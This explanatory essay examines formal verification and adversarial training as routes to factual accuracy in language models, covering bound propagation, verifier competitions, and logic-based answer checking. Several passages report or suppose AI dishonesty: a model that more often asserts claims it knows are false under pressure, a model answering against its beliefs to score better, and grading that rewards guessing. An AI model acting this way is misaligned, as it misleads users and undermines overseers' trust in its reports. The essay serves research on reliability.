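# Formal verification and adversarial training as routes to factual accuracy in language models

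## What it would take to guarantee accuracy

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, so it answers a question by producing words that plausibly follow it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions on nearly every subject, and some of what they state is false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

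Most remedies make hallucinations rarer, but two methods might rule some of them out altogether. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system or statement meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers have long used it on computer chips and safety-critical software. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails, adding them to its training, and repeating. It became prominent in image recognition after researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a program mislabel it. Neither method was originally developed for factual accuracy, and applying them to it raises the question of what exactly they would guarantee.

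### Why fluent text need not be true

A language model takes the text so far as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this for every token in the answer.

The probabilities come from training on a vast collection of human writing. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this quantity small:

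−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

Each term in the formula is small when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. No term depends on whether the text is true. Suppose seven in ten documents containing the words "breaking a mirror brings" continue with "seven years of bad luck". The model with the best score on those documents will give the superstition a probability of about 70%. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses this superstition as an example of the misconceptions that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, picked up from people. Prompting GPT-3 to answer accurately reduced these misconceptions considerably but did not eliminate them.

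Developers then train the model further, rewarding answers that human raters or automatic graders approve. This encourages truth as far as the graders can recognise it, along with anything else the grading favours, such as guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

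### Accuracy, honesty and faithfulness

Factual accuracy is the degree to which a model's statements about the world are true. A model is honest when what it says matches what it internally represents as true. An honest model can still be wrong. Evans's *Truthful and honest AI* gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat and says so. A model can also be accurate without being honest, as when it believes the Earth is flat but answers "round" because that scores better on science quizzes.

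An answer is faithful if it matches a document that the user has supplied. If a museum leaflet misprints the year of a battle, a summary that repeats the misprint is faithful but inaccurate. Silently correcting the year would make the summary accurate, but it would no longer be faithful to the leaflet. Checking faithfulness requires only the leaflet, while checking accuracy requires knowing the actual year of the battle.

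Honesty and accuracy can change separately in a single model. Anthropic found its Mythos 5.1 model less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions answered from memory, which test accuracy, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Improving the model's honesty might not change its accuracy, or the reverse.

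Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only when S is true, and honest if it states S only when it believes S. They choose truth as the target, for reasons that bear directly on verification. Nobody has a settled way to determine what a model believes. If GPT-3 can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson "no", it is unclear which answer GPT-3 itself "knows". A system that gains from stating a falsehood can also comply with a rule of honesty by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. And a large system made of many parts may produce a falsehood without any part contradicting its own beliefs, much as a company can mislead the public through a misinformed spokesperson.

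The choice requires someone to know what is true. Evans and colleagues accept that perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, and they set a lower standard, which is to avoid negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to understand this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information the system had, how well AI of its time could understand the topic, and the standard of evidence in the field. It does not depend on the system's reasons for making the statement. Even a claim that is more likely true than false can fail to meet the standard if the model states it with far more confidence than the evidence supports.

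This standard is sensible for a regulator or a court but awkward to use in a proof, because "unacceptably likely" and "feasible" are matters of judgement, and the standard is supposed to get stricter as the technology improves.

A guarantee of accuracy is easy to meet if it doesn't restrict abstention (declining to answer), because a system that never states anything satisfies both conditions above. Evans and colleagues therefore want a system's statements to be true and the system to be willing to state what is true when asked. They compare these requirements to soundness and completeness in logic, where soundness means deriving only what follows and completeness means being able to derive everything that follows.

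### How often leading models are wrong

Published error rates for late-2026 models vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is an independent test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best results on it. It answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so.

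The same tester also publishes a "hallucination rate", calculated from the same set of answers but with a different denominator. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, to measure how often the model answers when it should have admitted ignorance. For Fable 5.2, this is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third lowest, at 8%. It ranks third because it declines to answer when unsure, which any model can do to score well on this measure.

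A newer model can give more correct answers than its predecessor and also more wrong ones. In September, on an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly, against 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But on the questions it did not get right, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer 72.6% of the time, against 63.6% for Fable 5. It was therefore wrong on about 24% of all questions, up from 22%, and the two increases cancelled out in the net score.

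These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the questions are hard by design and the October revision removed those that had become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error in its reply and whether it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the sample consists of cases that had already gone wrong.

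### From the average to the worst case

All of these figures are averages over some collection of questions. If D is a distribution of questions, a claim of average-case accuracy has the form:

the probability that the answer to x is false, when x comes from D, is at most ε.

A worst-case guarantee is an assurance about every allowed input. If X is the set of allowed questions, it has the form:

for every x in X, the answer to x is not false.

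Even a small average error rate ε over a distribution of questions D falls short of a guarantee that every answer is true. A model that errs on one question in ten thousand still states about a hundred falsehoods a day if it answers a million questions daily, and the average doesn't show where they fall. They may cluster on one drug or one statute. Someone who wants a falsehood, perhaps a fabricated quotation attributed to a respectable source, also doesn't draw questions from D. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of causing a failure, a thousand independent attempts produce at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

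To measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. The test covers harmful assistance rather than false statements, but the same scoring would suit factual questions. It would get stricter as n grows, but passing it would never guarantee accuracy on every input.

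Evans asks for what he calls robust truthfulness, which ideally means that a model stays truthful on any well-formed input in natural language, including inputs from people trying to make it say something false. He thinks a ban on ever generating a false statement is probably too strict, since a model may blamelessly misunderstand a newly coined word, and he suggests requiring the model to correct an error quickly once somebody points it out. Evans and colleagues list adversarial training among their ideas for achieving robust truthfulness, along with more transparent systems and methods in which AI helps people supervise other AI.

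In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, writing about a related problem, set out three ways to improve a machine-learning system's worst-case performance: adversarial training, verification, and transparency, which means looking inside a model to see how it reaches its outputs. He was concerned with powerful systems that could do irreversible damage by failing once, even if they did well on average.

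Christiano's optimism came with a restriction. He was mainly interested in malign failures, where a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and much less in failures of plain incompetence. He also thought verification most promising for "easy" properties, which a model can satisfy with room to spare. Most factual errors come from incompetence, and stating only truths is not an easy property unless the model is allowed to stay silent. His optimism therefore applies much more to deliberate deception than to factual mistakes such as a wrong date.

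### The adversary and the certificate

Both routes start from a specification, which is a precise written requirement for the model's behavior. A small specification might require the model to output 79 for each of a million ways of asking for the atomic number of gold. Most facts are far harder to specify this precisely. An adversary is a person, program or model that searches for inputs that violate the specification. A certificate is a checkable proof that no input in a stated set does so.

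For a fixed model, specification and set of inputs, an adversary can prove that the model violates the specification by finding one bad input. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might have succeeded. The difficulty of finding every failure is the persistent weakness of adversarial training. A certificate from formal verification proves that the set contains no bad inputs.

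The crudest certificate is a list of all possible inputs, with a check that the model does well on each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of twenty tokens, which is far too many to check. Christiano described finding a certificate as the dual of the adversary's problem. In optimisation, dual problems are paired so that a solution to one puts a limit on the other. Let v(x) measure how badly the model violates the specification on input x, with any value above zero counting as a violation. Each input x the adversary tries shows that the worst case is at least v(x). A certificate puts an upper bound on the worst case, and if that bound is zero or less, no adversary can find a violation.

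Verification shortens the certificate by giving the adversary more freedom than real inputs allow. For example, a program might take a number x between 0 and 1, copy it, and subtract the copy from the original. The output is always 0. If the adversary can choose the original and the copy separately, the output can be anything from −1 to 1. This range is enough to prove, in one line of arithmetic, that the output is below 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs. It isn't enough to prove that the output is below 0.5, although that is also true, because the adversary can choose 1 and 0, a pair that no real input produces. Success in this kind of verification is therefore conclusive, but failure may only mean that the method is too imprecise.

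Adversarial training needs a judge who can recognise a failure from one question and one answer, whereas a conventional proof needs the requirement written out in advance for every input in the set. Christiano conceded that this looks at first like an unfixable obstacle. He suggested, among other things, a hybrid that keeps the judge, extends its verdicts to the overpowered adversary's impossible moves, and trains an adversary against the extended judge. The result would have a statistical meaning and would no longer be a traditional certificate. He expected verification to yield partial solutions that would have to be combined with other methods.

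The best-known plan specifically for truthful language models uses adversarial training but not formal proof. Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, proposed building models that are competitive with others and avoid negligent falsehoods, taking the definition from Evans and colleagues. He considered WebGPT an early attempt, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited references, which made its answers easier to check. Hilton thought that a truthful text-only assistant would take a lot of work but no fundamental new insight. It would combine better base models, WebGPT's methods, adversarial training, and some form of debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge. For the adversarial training, developers would search for tasks that lead the model into negligent falsehoods and train it to do better on them. The goal would be a model that still avoids such falsehoods when other people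 try to elicit them.

One reader of the proposal worried that developers might get honest answers 98% of the time and conclude that the problem was 98% solved, when the last 2% could be the questions least like the training data. Hilton replied that finding such questions was part of what he meant by adversarial training. The reader was not much reassured, because adding labelled examples of hard cases would broaden the training data, and the worry was about questions that still fell outside it.

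## Proving properties of the network itself

However long an adversary searches, it leaves open every input it has not tried. A verifier works on a whole set of inputs at once. It takes a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a required property ψ of the output, and tries to prove:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

The set X is usually infinite, because the inputs are lists of real numbers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how verifiers handle this in practice. Verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates ψ, and prove the property by showing that none exists. Many can also return "unknown".

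### Carrying ranges through the layers

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and passes the results through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Here is a very small network with two inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2·h₂

Suppose x₁ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the requirement is that y is positive. The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest conceivable y combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂:

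y ≥ 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4

This proves that y is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set. The true minimum is 0.6, at x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.1, so the bound is somewhat loose.

If both intervals are widened to ±0.2, x₁ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2. The smallest h₁ is then 0.6 and the largest h₂ is 0.4, which gives y ≥ −0.2. The true minimum is 0.2, so the property still holds, but this method can't prove it. The bound is too loose because h₁ reaches 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.8, while h₂ reaches 0.4 only when x₁ is 1.2. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this shared dependence on x₁, so, like the overpowered adversary earlier, it combines values that no single input can produce.

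The looseness compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds at some inner layers of two networks. The final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 units in the four-layer network and by more than 700 in the six-layer network. They were still valid, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

### Keeping track of the inputs

CROWN, the method behind the most successful current verifiers, bounds each output by a linear formula in the original inputs. On the widened example it works as follows. The input to h₁ never falls below 0.6, so the ReLU has no effect and h₁ = x₁ − x₂ exactly. The input to h₂, call it z, runs from −0.4 to 0.4. Over that range the graph of ReLU has a bend in it, and CROWN lays a straight line on top, from 0 at the left end to 0.4 at the right:

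h₂ ≤ 0.5·z + 0.2, where z = x₁ + x₂ − 1

Putting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 2·[0.5·(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.2] = 0.6 − 2·x₂

The x₁ terms have cancelled, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. Since x₂ is at most 0.2, y is at least 0.2, which completes the proof. The bound equals the true minimum here, but in a larger network the straight lines leave a gap at every ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive, and the gaps add up. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of some of the lines, neuron by neuron, to tighten the final bound as much as it can.

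By 2021, verification methods had handled neural networks of up to a million neurons, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Most of that work showed that small changes to an image would not change the label the network assigned to it.

### Splitting, and why exact answers are expensive

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can cut the set into pieces and bound each one separately, a method called branch and bound. In the widened example, even plain interval arithmetic succeeds after two cuts. The first cut, at x₁ = 1.0, gives a bound on y of 0.2 for x₁ between 0.8 and 1.0, and a bound of exactly 0 for x₁ between 1.0 and 1.2. The second piece still needs a positive bound, and cutting it at 1.1 gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.1. All three pieces now have positive bounds, so y is positive on the whole set.

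A verifier can also split on the state of a ReLU. If h₂ is off, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.6. If h₂ is on, y = 2 − x₁ − 3·x₂, which is at least 0.2. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods find its exact minimum.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, used this fact to give exact answers. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. Here the conditions are the network's equations, the limits on the inputs, and the negation of the required property. If they can't all hold, no counterexample exists. Reluplex adapted the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems, to handle ReLUs.

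Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems with no known algorithm that is fast in every case. Known verifiers that always reach an answer therefore need exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers that rely on bounds alone avoid this by sometimes returning "unknown".

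Worst cases are not typical, though, and verification has improved greatly in practice. One standard test uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to check ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems based on these networks and properties. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and computes bounds for thousands of pieces of a problem in parallel on a graphics processor.

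### Training a network that is easy to verify

A network's weights affect how loose its bounds are, so developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training computes a bound on the worst output over a small region around each training example and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. Adversarial training instead uses the worst input a search finds. The search underestimates the true worst case while the bound overestimates it, and some of the best recent results come from combining the two methods.

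The 2026 competition included six image classifiers trained with such a mixture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one of them labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of images, the label was correct and a verifier could also prove that it would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. When the guarantee had to cover 8 steps, the same design labelled 57.2% of images correctly, and 35.5% were both correct and provably stable. The wider guarantee therefore came with much lower ordinary accuracy, a loss that Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, name as a limit on the practical use of certified training.

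Checking the results is also slow. Across the six classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 2,994 of 60,000 cases within the limit of 1,000 seconds per case. Some of those images may well be safe, but this has not been proven.

### From pixels to sentences

A word like "doctor" can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Language networks get around this by converting each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding. Replacing a word with a synonym then means jumping from one point to another in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

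In 2019 two groups, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, used interval bounds to certify small text classifiers against word substitutions. The method fixes a list of allowed substitutes for each word and draws a box around their embeddings. A sentence of twenty words with five substitutes each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, and one pass of interval bounds through the network covers them all. If the label stays the same throughout the boxes, no combination of the listed substitutes can change it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) lists POPQORN and Cert-RNN among the tools that certify recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and DeepT among the more recent tools that certify transformers, the design behind today's language models.

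The box makes this feasible. A verifier can't check every possible text one by one, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that verification is practical only for sets with a compact description that a program can reason about as a whole.

But a compact region of numbers may describe a meaning poorly. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. Their main example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, because some proposed laws would require it to answer honestly. People can phrase this question in endless ways, so a proof covering a whole region of phrasings is attractive.

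Most points in such a region correspond to no sentence. The proof is still valid, but it may be harder, since the verifier has to cover points that no user could produce. The bigger practical problem is that the region may contain hardly any sentences except the one at its centre. Casadio and colleagues found that shrinking a ball around a sentence makes it easier to verify but less likely to contain the new phrasings that the guarantee was meant to cover.

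They got better results by embedding a sentence together with a set of paraphrases and fitting a rotated box around those points. The boxes were easier to verify than plain balls and also captured more unseen sentences. Training the classifier against the worst points inside these boxes improved results further, and by more than standard adversarial training or adding more examples did.

However, the paraphrases themselves can be wrong. The language model Vicuna paraphrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the paraphrase's embedding lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as though it contained that question. This mistake is hard to notice by inspecting the region, because no general method exists for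 turning a point in it back into a sentence.

### How large a network anyone can verify

The annual competition gives the best overview of what current verifiers can do. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 it ranked 13 programs, and the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks vary widely in size, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

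| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Every point in a box of paraphrases gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | The advice meets set requirements across ranges of flight conditions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label when each colour value shifts by 1 step in 255 |
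| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | An image keeps its label under small changes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when between one and all of its 150,528 input values change |

The 94% success rate applies to problems and time limits designed for a verification contest, so it doesn't estimate the chance of verifying an arbitrary network. The vision transformers, for example, had to be simplified to be verifiable at all. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced a standard component, and the resulting models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

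The text problems are smaller still. For the sentence classifiers, a separate language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and the competition's networks take only 30 numbers derived from it as input. Each network has a single hidden layer of 128 units and sorts sentences into two classes. The proof covers only this last step, not the much larger model that produced the embedding. The classifiers' designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of a bigger system. That seems sensible, but a filter on questions gives little assurance about the answers.

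The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which two researchers built over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and had none. Some discrepancies arise because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network. Many of the results must currently be taken on trust, but the organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

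Transformers are harder to verify than their parameter counts suggest. To calculate one word's attention to another, a transformer multiplies numbers computed from the first word by numbers computed from the second. When the input is uncertain, both factors are uncertain, and a linear bound on their product is crude. For example, if q and k each lie between −1 and 1, the plane q − k + 1 is never below the product qk, so it is a valid upper bound. But at q = 1 and k = −1, the plane gives 3 while the product is −1. The plane k − q + 1 is also valid and is exact at that corner, but it is off by 4 at the opposite one.

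Taking whichever plane is lower at each point would be better, but the result is no longer flat, and carrying both options through every multiplication leads to an exponential number of combinations. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by writing the lower of two numbers a and b as a − ReLU(a − b), so that the well-developed techniques for bounding ReLUs apply. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested the method on 1,400 problems from ten small sentiment classifiers and got tighter results than the previous best method on most of them. They still describe the verification of transformers as being at a very early stage.

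Two recent attempts at verification used a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model's most likely next token would stay the same if every number in the input's embeddings changed by up to 0.002. They certified this for 45 of 50 inputs when they compared that token with only the 20 leading candidates, and for 20 inputs when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

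This is impressive for a model of that size, but the result has two limitations. First, the allowed movement is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. No reworded sentence is that close to the original, so the result covers only tiny numerical disturbances that a person couldn't cause by typing a question. Second, the calculation relies on an estimate of its own approximation error, which Zhang and colleagues obtained by sampling and then doubled for safety. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence, but a strict proof would need a derived bound instead of an estimate.

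Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions that do contain real synonyms, but they verified only single components of GPT-2 because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. For each word, they took the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, which is the smallest region that contains those embeddings and the straight line between any two points in the region. They proved how closely a simpler, more readable network matches the component it replaces. They propose verifying a full model block by block, by showing that every output of one block falls within the set of inputs already verified for the next. At the only GPT-2 layer for which they report a figure, the verified set is still about five times too small.

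They also found that GPT-2 changes its next token in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced with a synonym. The model lacks the property on those inputs, so even a verifier with tighter bounds could not prove it.

Current language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. One with 100 billion is about 700 times the size of VGG-16, over a million times the size of the competition's vision transformers, and 25 million times the size of its sentence classifiers. Time is one obstacle. Zhang and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per input to examine the attention in one layer of a GPT-2 version with 355 million parameters. Memory is another, since the standard tools keep the weights and the bounding formulas on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin roughly halved peak memory use by splitting both across two processors, but this loosened the bounds in deeper networks.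 More hardware will help with time and memory, but the bounds would still loosen with depth.

All of these results on GPT-2 also concern a single step, so an answer of fifty tokens would need fifty certificates.

### A stable answer can be false

Suppose that someone overcame all of this and proved that a large model gives one fixed answer to a question in every wording within some region S. If x is the original question, the theorem would read:

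for every x′ in S, f(x′) = f(x).

The standard in this formula is the model's own answer, f(x), so even a better verifier could only use it to prove that the answer is stable, not that it is true. A model that replies "Sydney" whenever anyone asks for the capital of Australia satisfies the formula, as does one that always replies "I don't know".

Stability can still be useful to someone who knows the right answer. In image recognition, the network's output is usually compared with a label that a person has supplied, so the proof shows that the network is correct throughout the region. The same could work for a factual question, such as the atomic number of gold, if someone checks that f(x) is true and every question in S has the same true answer. A single human check would then cover a vast number of wordings.

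The embedding gap causes the most trouble for the second condition. Casadio and colleagues mention a user who asks, "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" Replacing "wine" with "water" may well change the right answer, but both words name drinks and appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings could be close together. If S contains both questions and their true answers differ, a certificate of stability proves that the model gets one of them wrong, and certified training on S would teach it to make that mistake.

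Counterexamples are more informative about truth than proofs. If two wordings ask the same thing and the model gives incompatible answers, at least one answer is false, even if nobody knows which. A changed token alone doesn't prove that the answers conflict, since "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" begin differently but agree.

A direct proof that a network's statements are true would need a property ψ that refers to the world as well as to the network. For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers could define acceptable advice using inequalities between a few numbers. No such formula exists for true statements in general, although some kinds of fact come much closer to having one than others.

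## Checking answers against rules written in logic

A verifier can also check each answer after the model has written it, instead of analyzing the network. The model's size then doesn't matter, because the proof concerns only one answer and a set of rules. The difficulty is in writing the rules precisely. This is feasible for a park's admission price, since the park's own policy sets the correct price.

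Researchers built such systems before anyone sold one. A language model translates ordinary language into formulas, and a conventional program does the deduction. *Logic-LM* (2023) guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the translation is correct. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has a model translate each problem ten times, runs a theorem prover on every translation, and takes a majority vote over the results. On computer-generated logic puzzles, GPT-4 got 98.3% right this way, 26 points more than when it reasoned in words. On puzzles experts wrote in more varied English, it got 72.5% right this way and 75.3% in words, which is not a significant difference.

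Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, turned the idea into a product called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. AWS announced it in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promising "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. A customer uploads a document such as a refund policy, and ARc checks a chatbot's answers against it. ARc translates the document into logical rules once, and people can correct those rules before anyone relies on them. The two research systems instead translate the background facts again for every problem.

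### From a document to variables and rules

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the service with a park's admission policy:

- Regular admission is $50, and low-season admission is 75% of that.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a flat $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission in credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in multiples of five. Using them caps the discount at 25%.
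- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A language model reads the document in pieces and writes variables and rules in a formal language that SMT solvers accept. This automatic translation from ordinary language is called autoformalization. Every variable has a type, which may be a number, true or false, or a fixed list of values such as age classes. It also has a description in English. Two of the park's rules come out like this:

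isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

2 × customerCredits ≤ feeAfterDiscount

The second is the limit on credits. If the model writes a malformed rule, ARc returns it with the error message for another attempt. ARc then merges the pieces so that a quantity mentioned in several places has only one name. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

The customer can then vet the result. ARc flags unused variables and contradictory rules, shows each rule in structured English for people who don't read logic, and uses the solver to generate test cases.

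### From an answer to a verdict

ARc sends each question and answer to three language models. Each model translates the pair into premises P, the facts of the case, and a conclusion C, the answer's claim. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", P is totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50 and C is isEntryAllowed.

Translations can look different but mean the same thing, such as "at least 50" and "not below 50", so an SMT solver compares their meanings. It counts how many of the three translations imply "if P, then C" without ruling out P, and by default all three must. If one model writes that entry is not allowed, ARc reports an ambiguous translation and gives no verdict. This is stricter than LINC's vote, which counts two translations with different meanings as agreeing if the prover returns "uncertain" for both.

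Agreement between translations still doesn't prove that they are right. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) found that a majority vote over translations chose an unsafe formula for 5 of 20 security requirements, though ARc's default is stricter and requires all translations to agree.

Once the translations agree, the solver tests whether the claim C follows from the rules M and the premises P (M ∧ P ⊨ C), meaning that C is true in every case where the rules and premises are all true. The solver does this by searching for a counterexample, as Reluplex does with a network.

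| Verdict | Condition | Example under the park's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: the rules contradict the premises | "The senior paid for a low-season visit with 30 credits, so …" |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the opposite of the conclusion follows | "Low-season admission before discounts is $40." |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the conclusion follows | "Low-season admission before discounts is $37.50." |
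| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | "A senior pays a $35.75 total in the low season." |

ARc tests for Impossible first because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Without this step, an answer about a visitor who breaks the rules on credits would count as Valid whatever it claimed.

An Impossible verdict can also expose a fault in the rules. An and colleagues asked about a Ryanair passenger whose flight left without them because the airline had denied them boarding. The airline's refund policy starts by ruling out refunds for anyone who missed a flight that operated, but later lists denied boarding as an exception. The translation had not made the first rule subject to the second, so the two contradicted each other for any such passenger.

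### The senior with $35.40

A senior has $35.40 and asks whether this is enough to visit the park in the low season. A chatbot replies that it is not. The obvious calculation supports the chatbot:

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75

The senior is 35 cents short. Credits look like a bad idea, because using them cuts the discount to 25% and raises the admission before tax:

37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125

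But a dollar of credit costs only 60 cents. The senior can use credits for half of $38.125, or about $19, and has to buy them in fives, so the most they can use is 15. These cost $9 and leave $23.125 to pay in cash:

(9 + 23.125) × 1.10 = $35.3375

This is six cents under budget. Buying only ten credits would bring the total to about $37.54, so 15 credits is the only purchase that works.

The solver finds a case without credits in which the senior can't enter and a case with 15 credits in which they can. "Not enough" therefore doesn't follow from the rules, and ARc returns Satisfiable with both cases. An and colleagues gave the same problem to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025. Both did the first calculation correctly but then dismissed credits because of the smaller discount, and approved the chatbot's answer.

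ARc's verdict of Satisfiable is arguably too mild. The senior asked whether a visit was possible, and it is, so "no" is wrong. ARc returns Satisfiable because the rules leave the number of credits open, and the translation turns the answer into a claim about whatever number the senior buys. Still, the feedback includes the purchase that would allow the visit, which is enough for a chatbot to correct itself.

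### What the 99% measures

For their main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a collection of questions whose answers hold only under stated conditions. The adapted version, ConditionalQA-logic, pairs 563 questions with answers, and 377 of the answers are correct. They made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by deleting a condition or reversing the conclusion. ARc translated the source documents into rules automatically, and nobody checked the rules. Three runs gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on correct answers and 558 on the rest.

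ARc approved 169 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones, so 94.4% of its approvals were right (its precision). It approved 14.9% of all the correct answers (its recall). Its accuracy, which counts both right approvals and right rejections, was 42.4%.

An and colleagues put most weight on another measure, which they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (false approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

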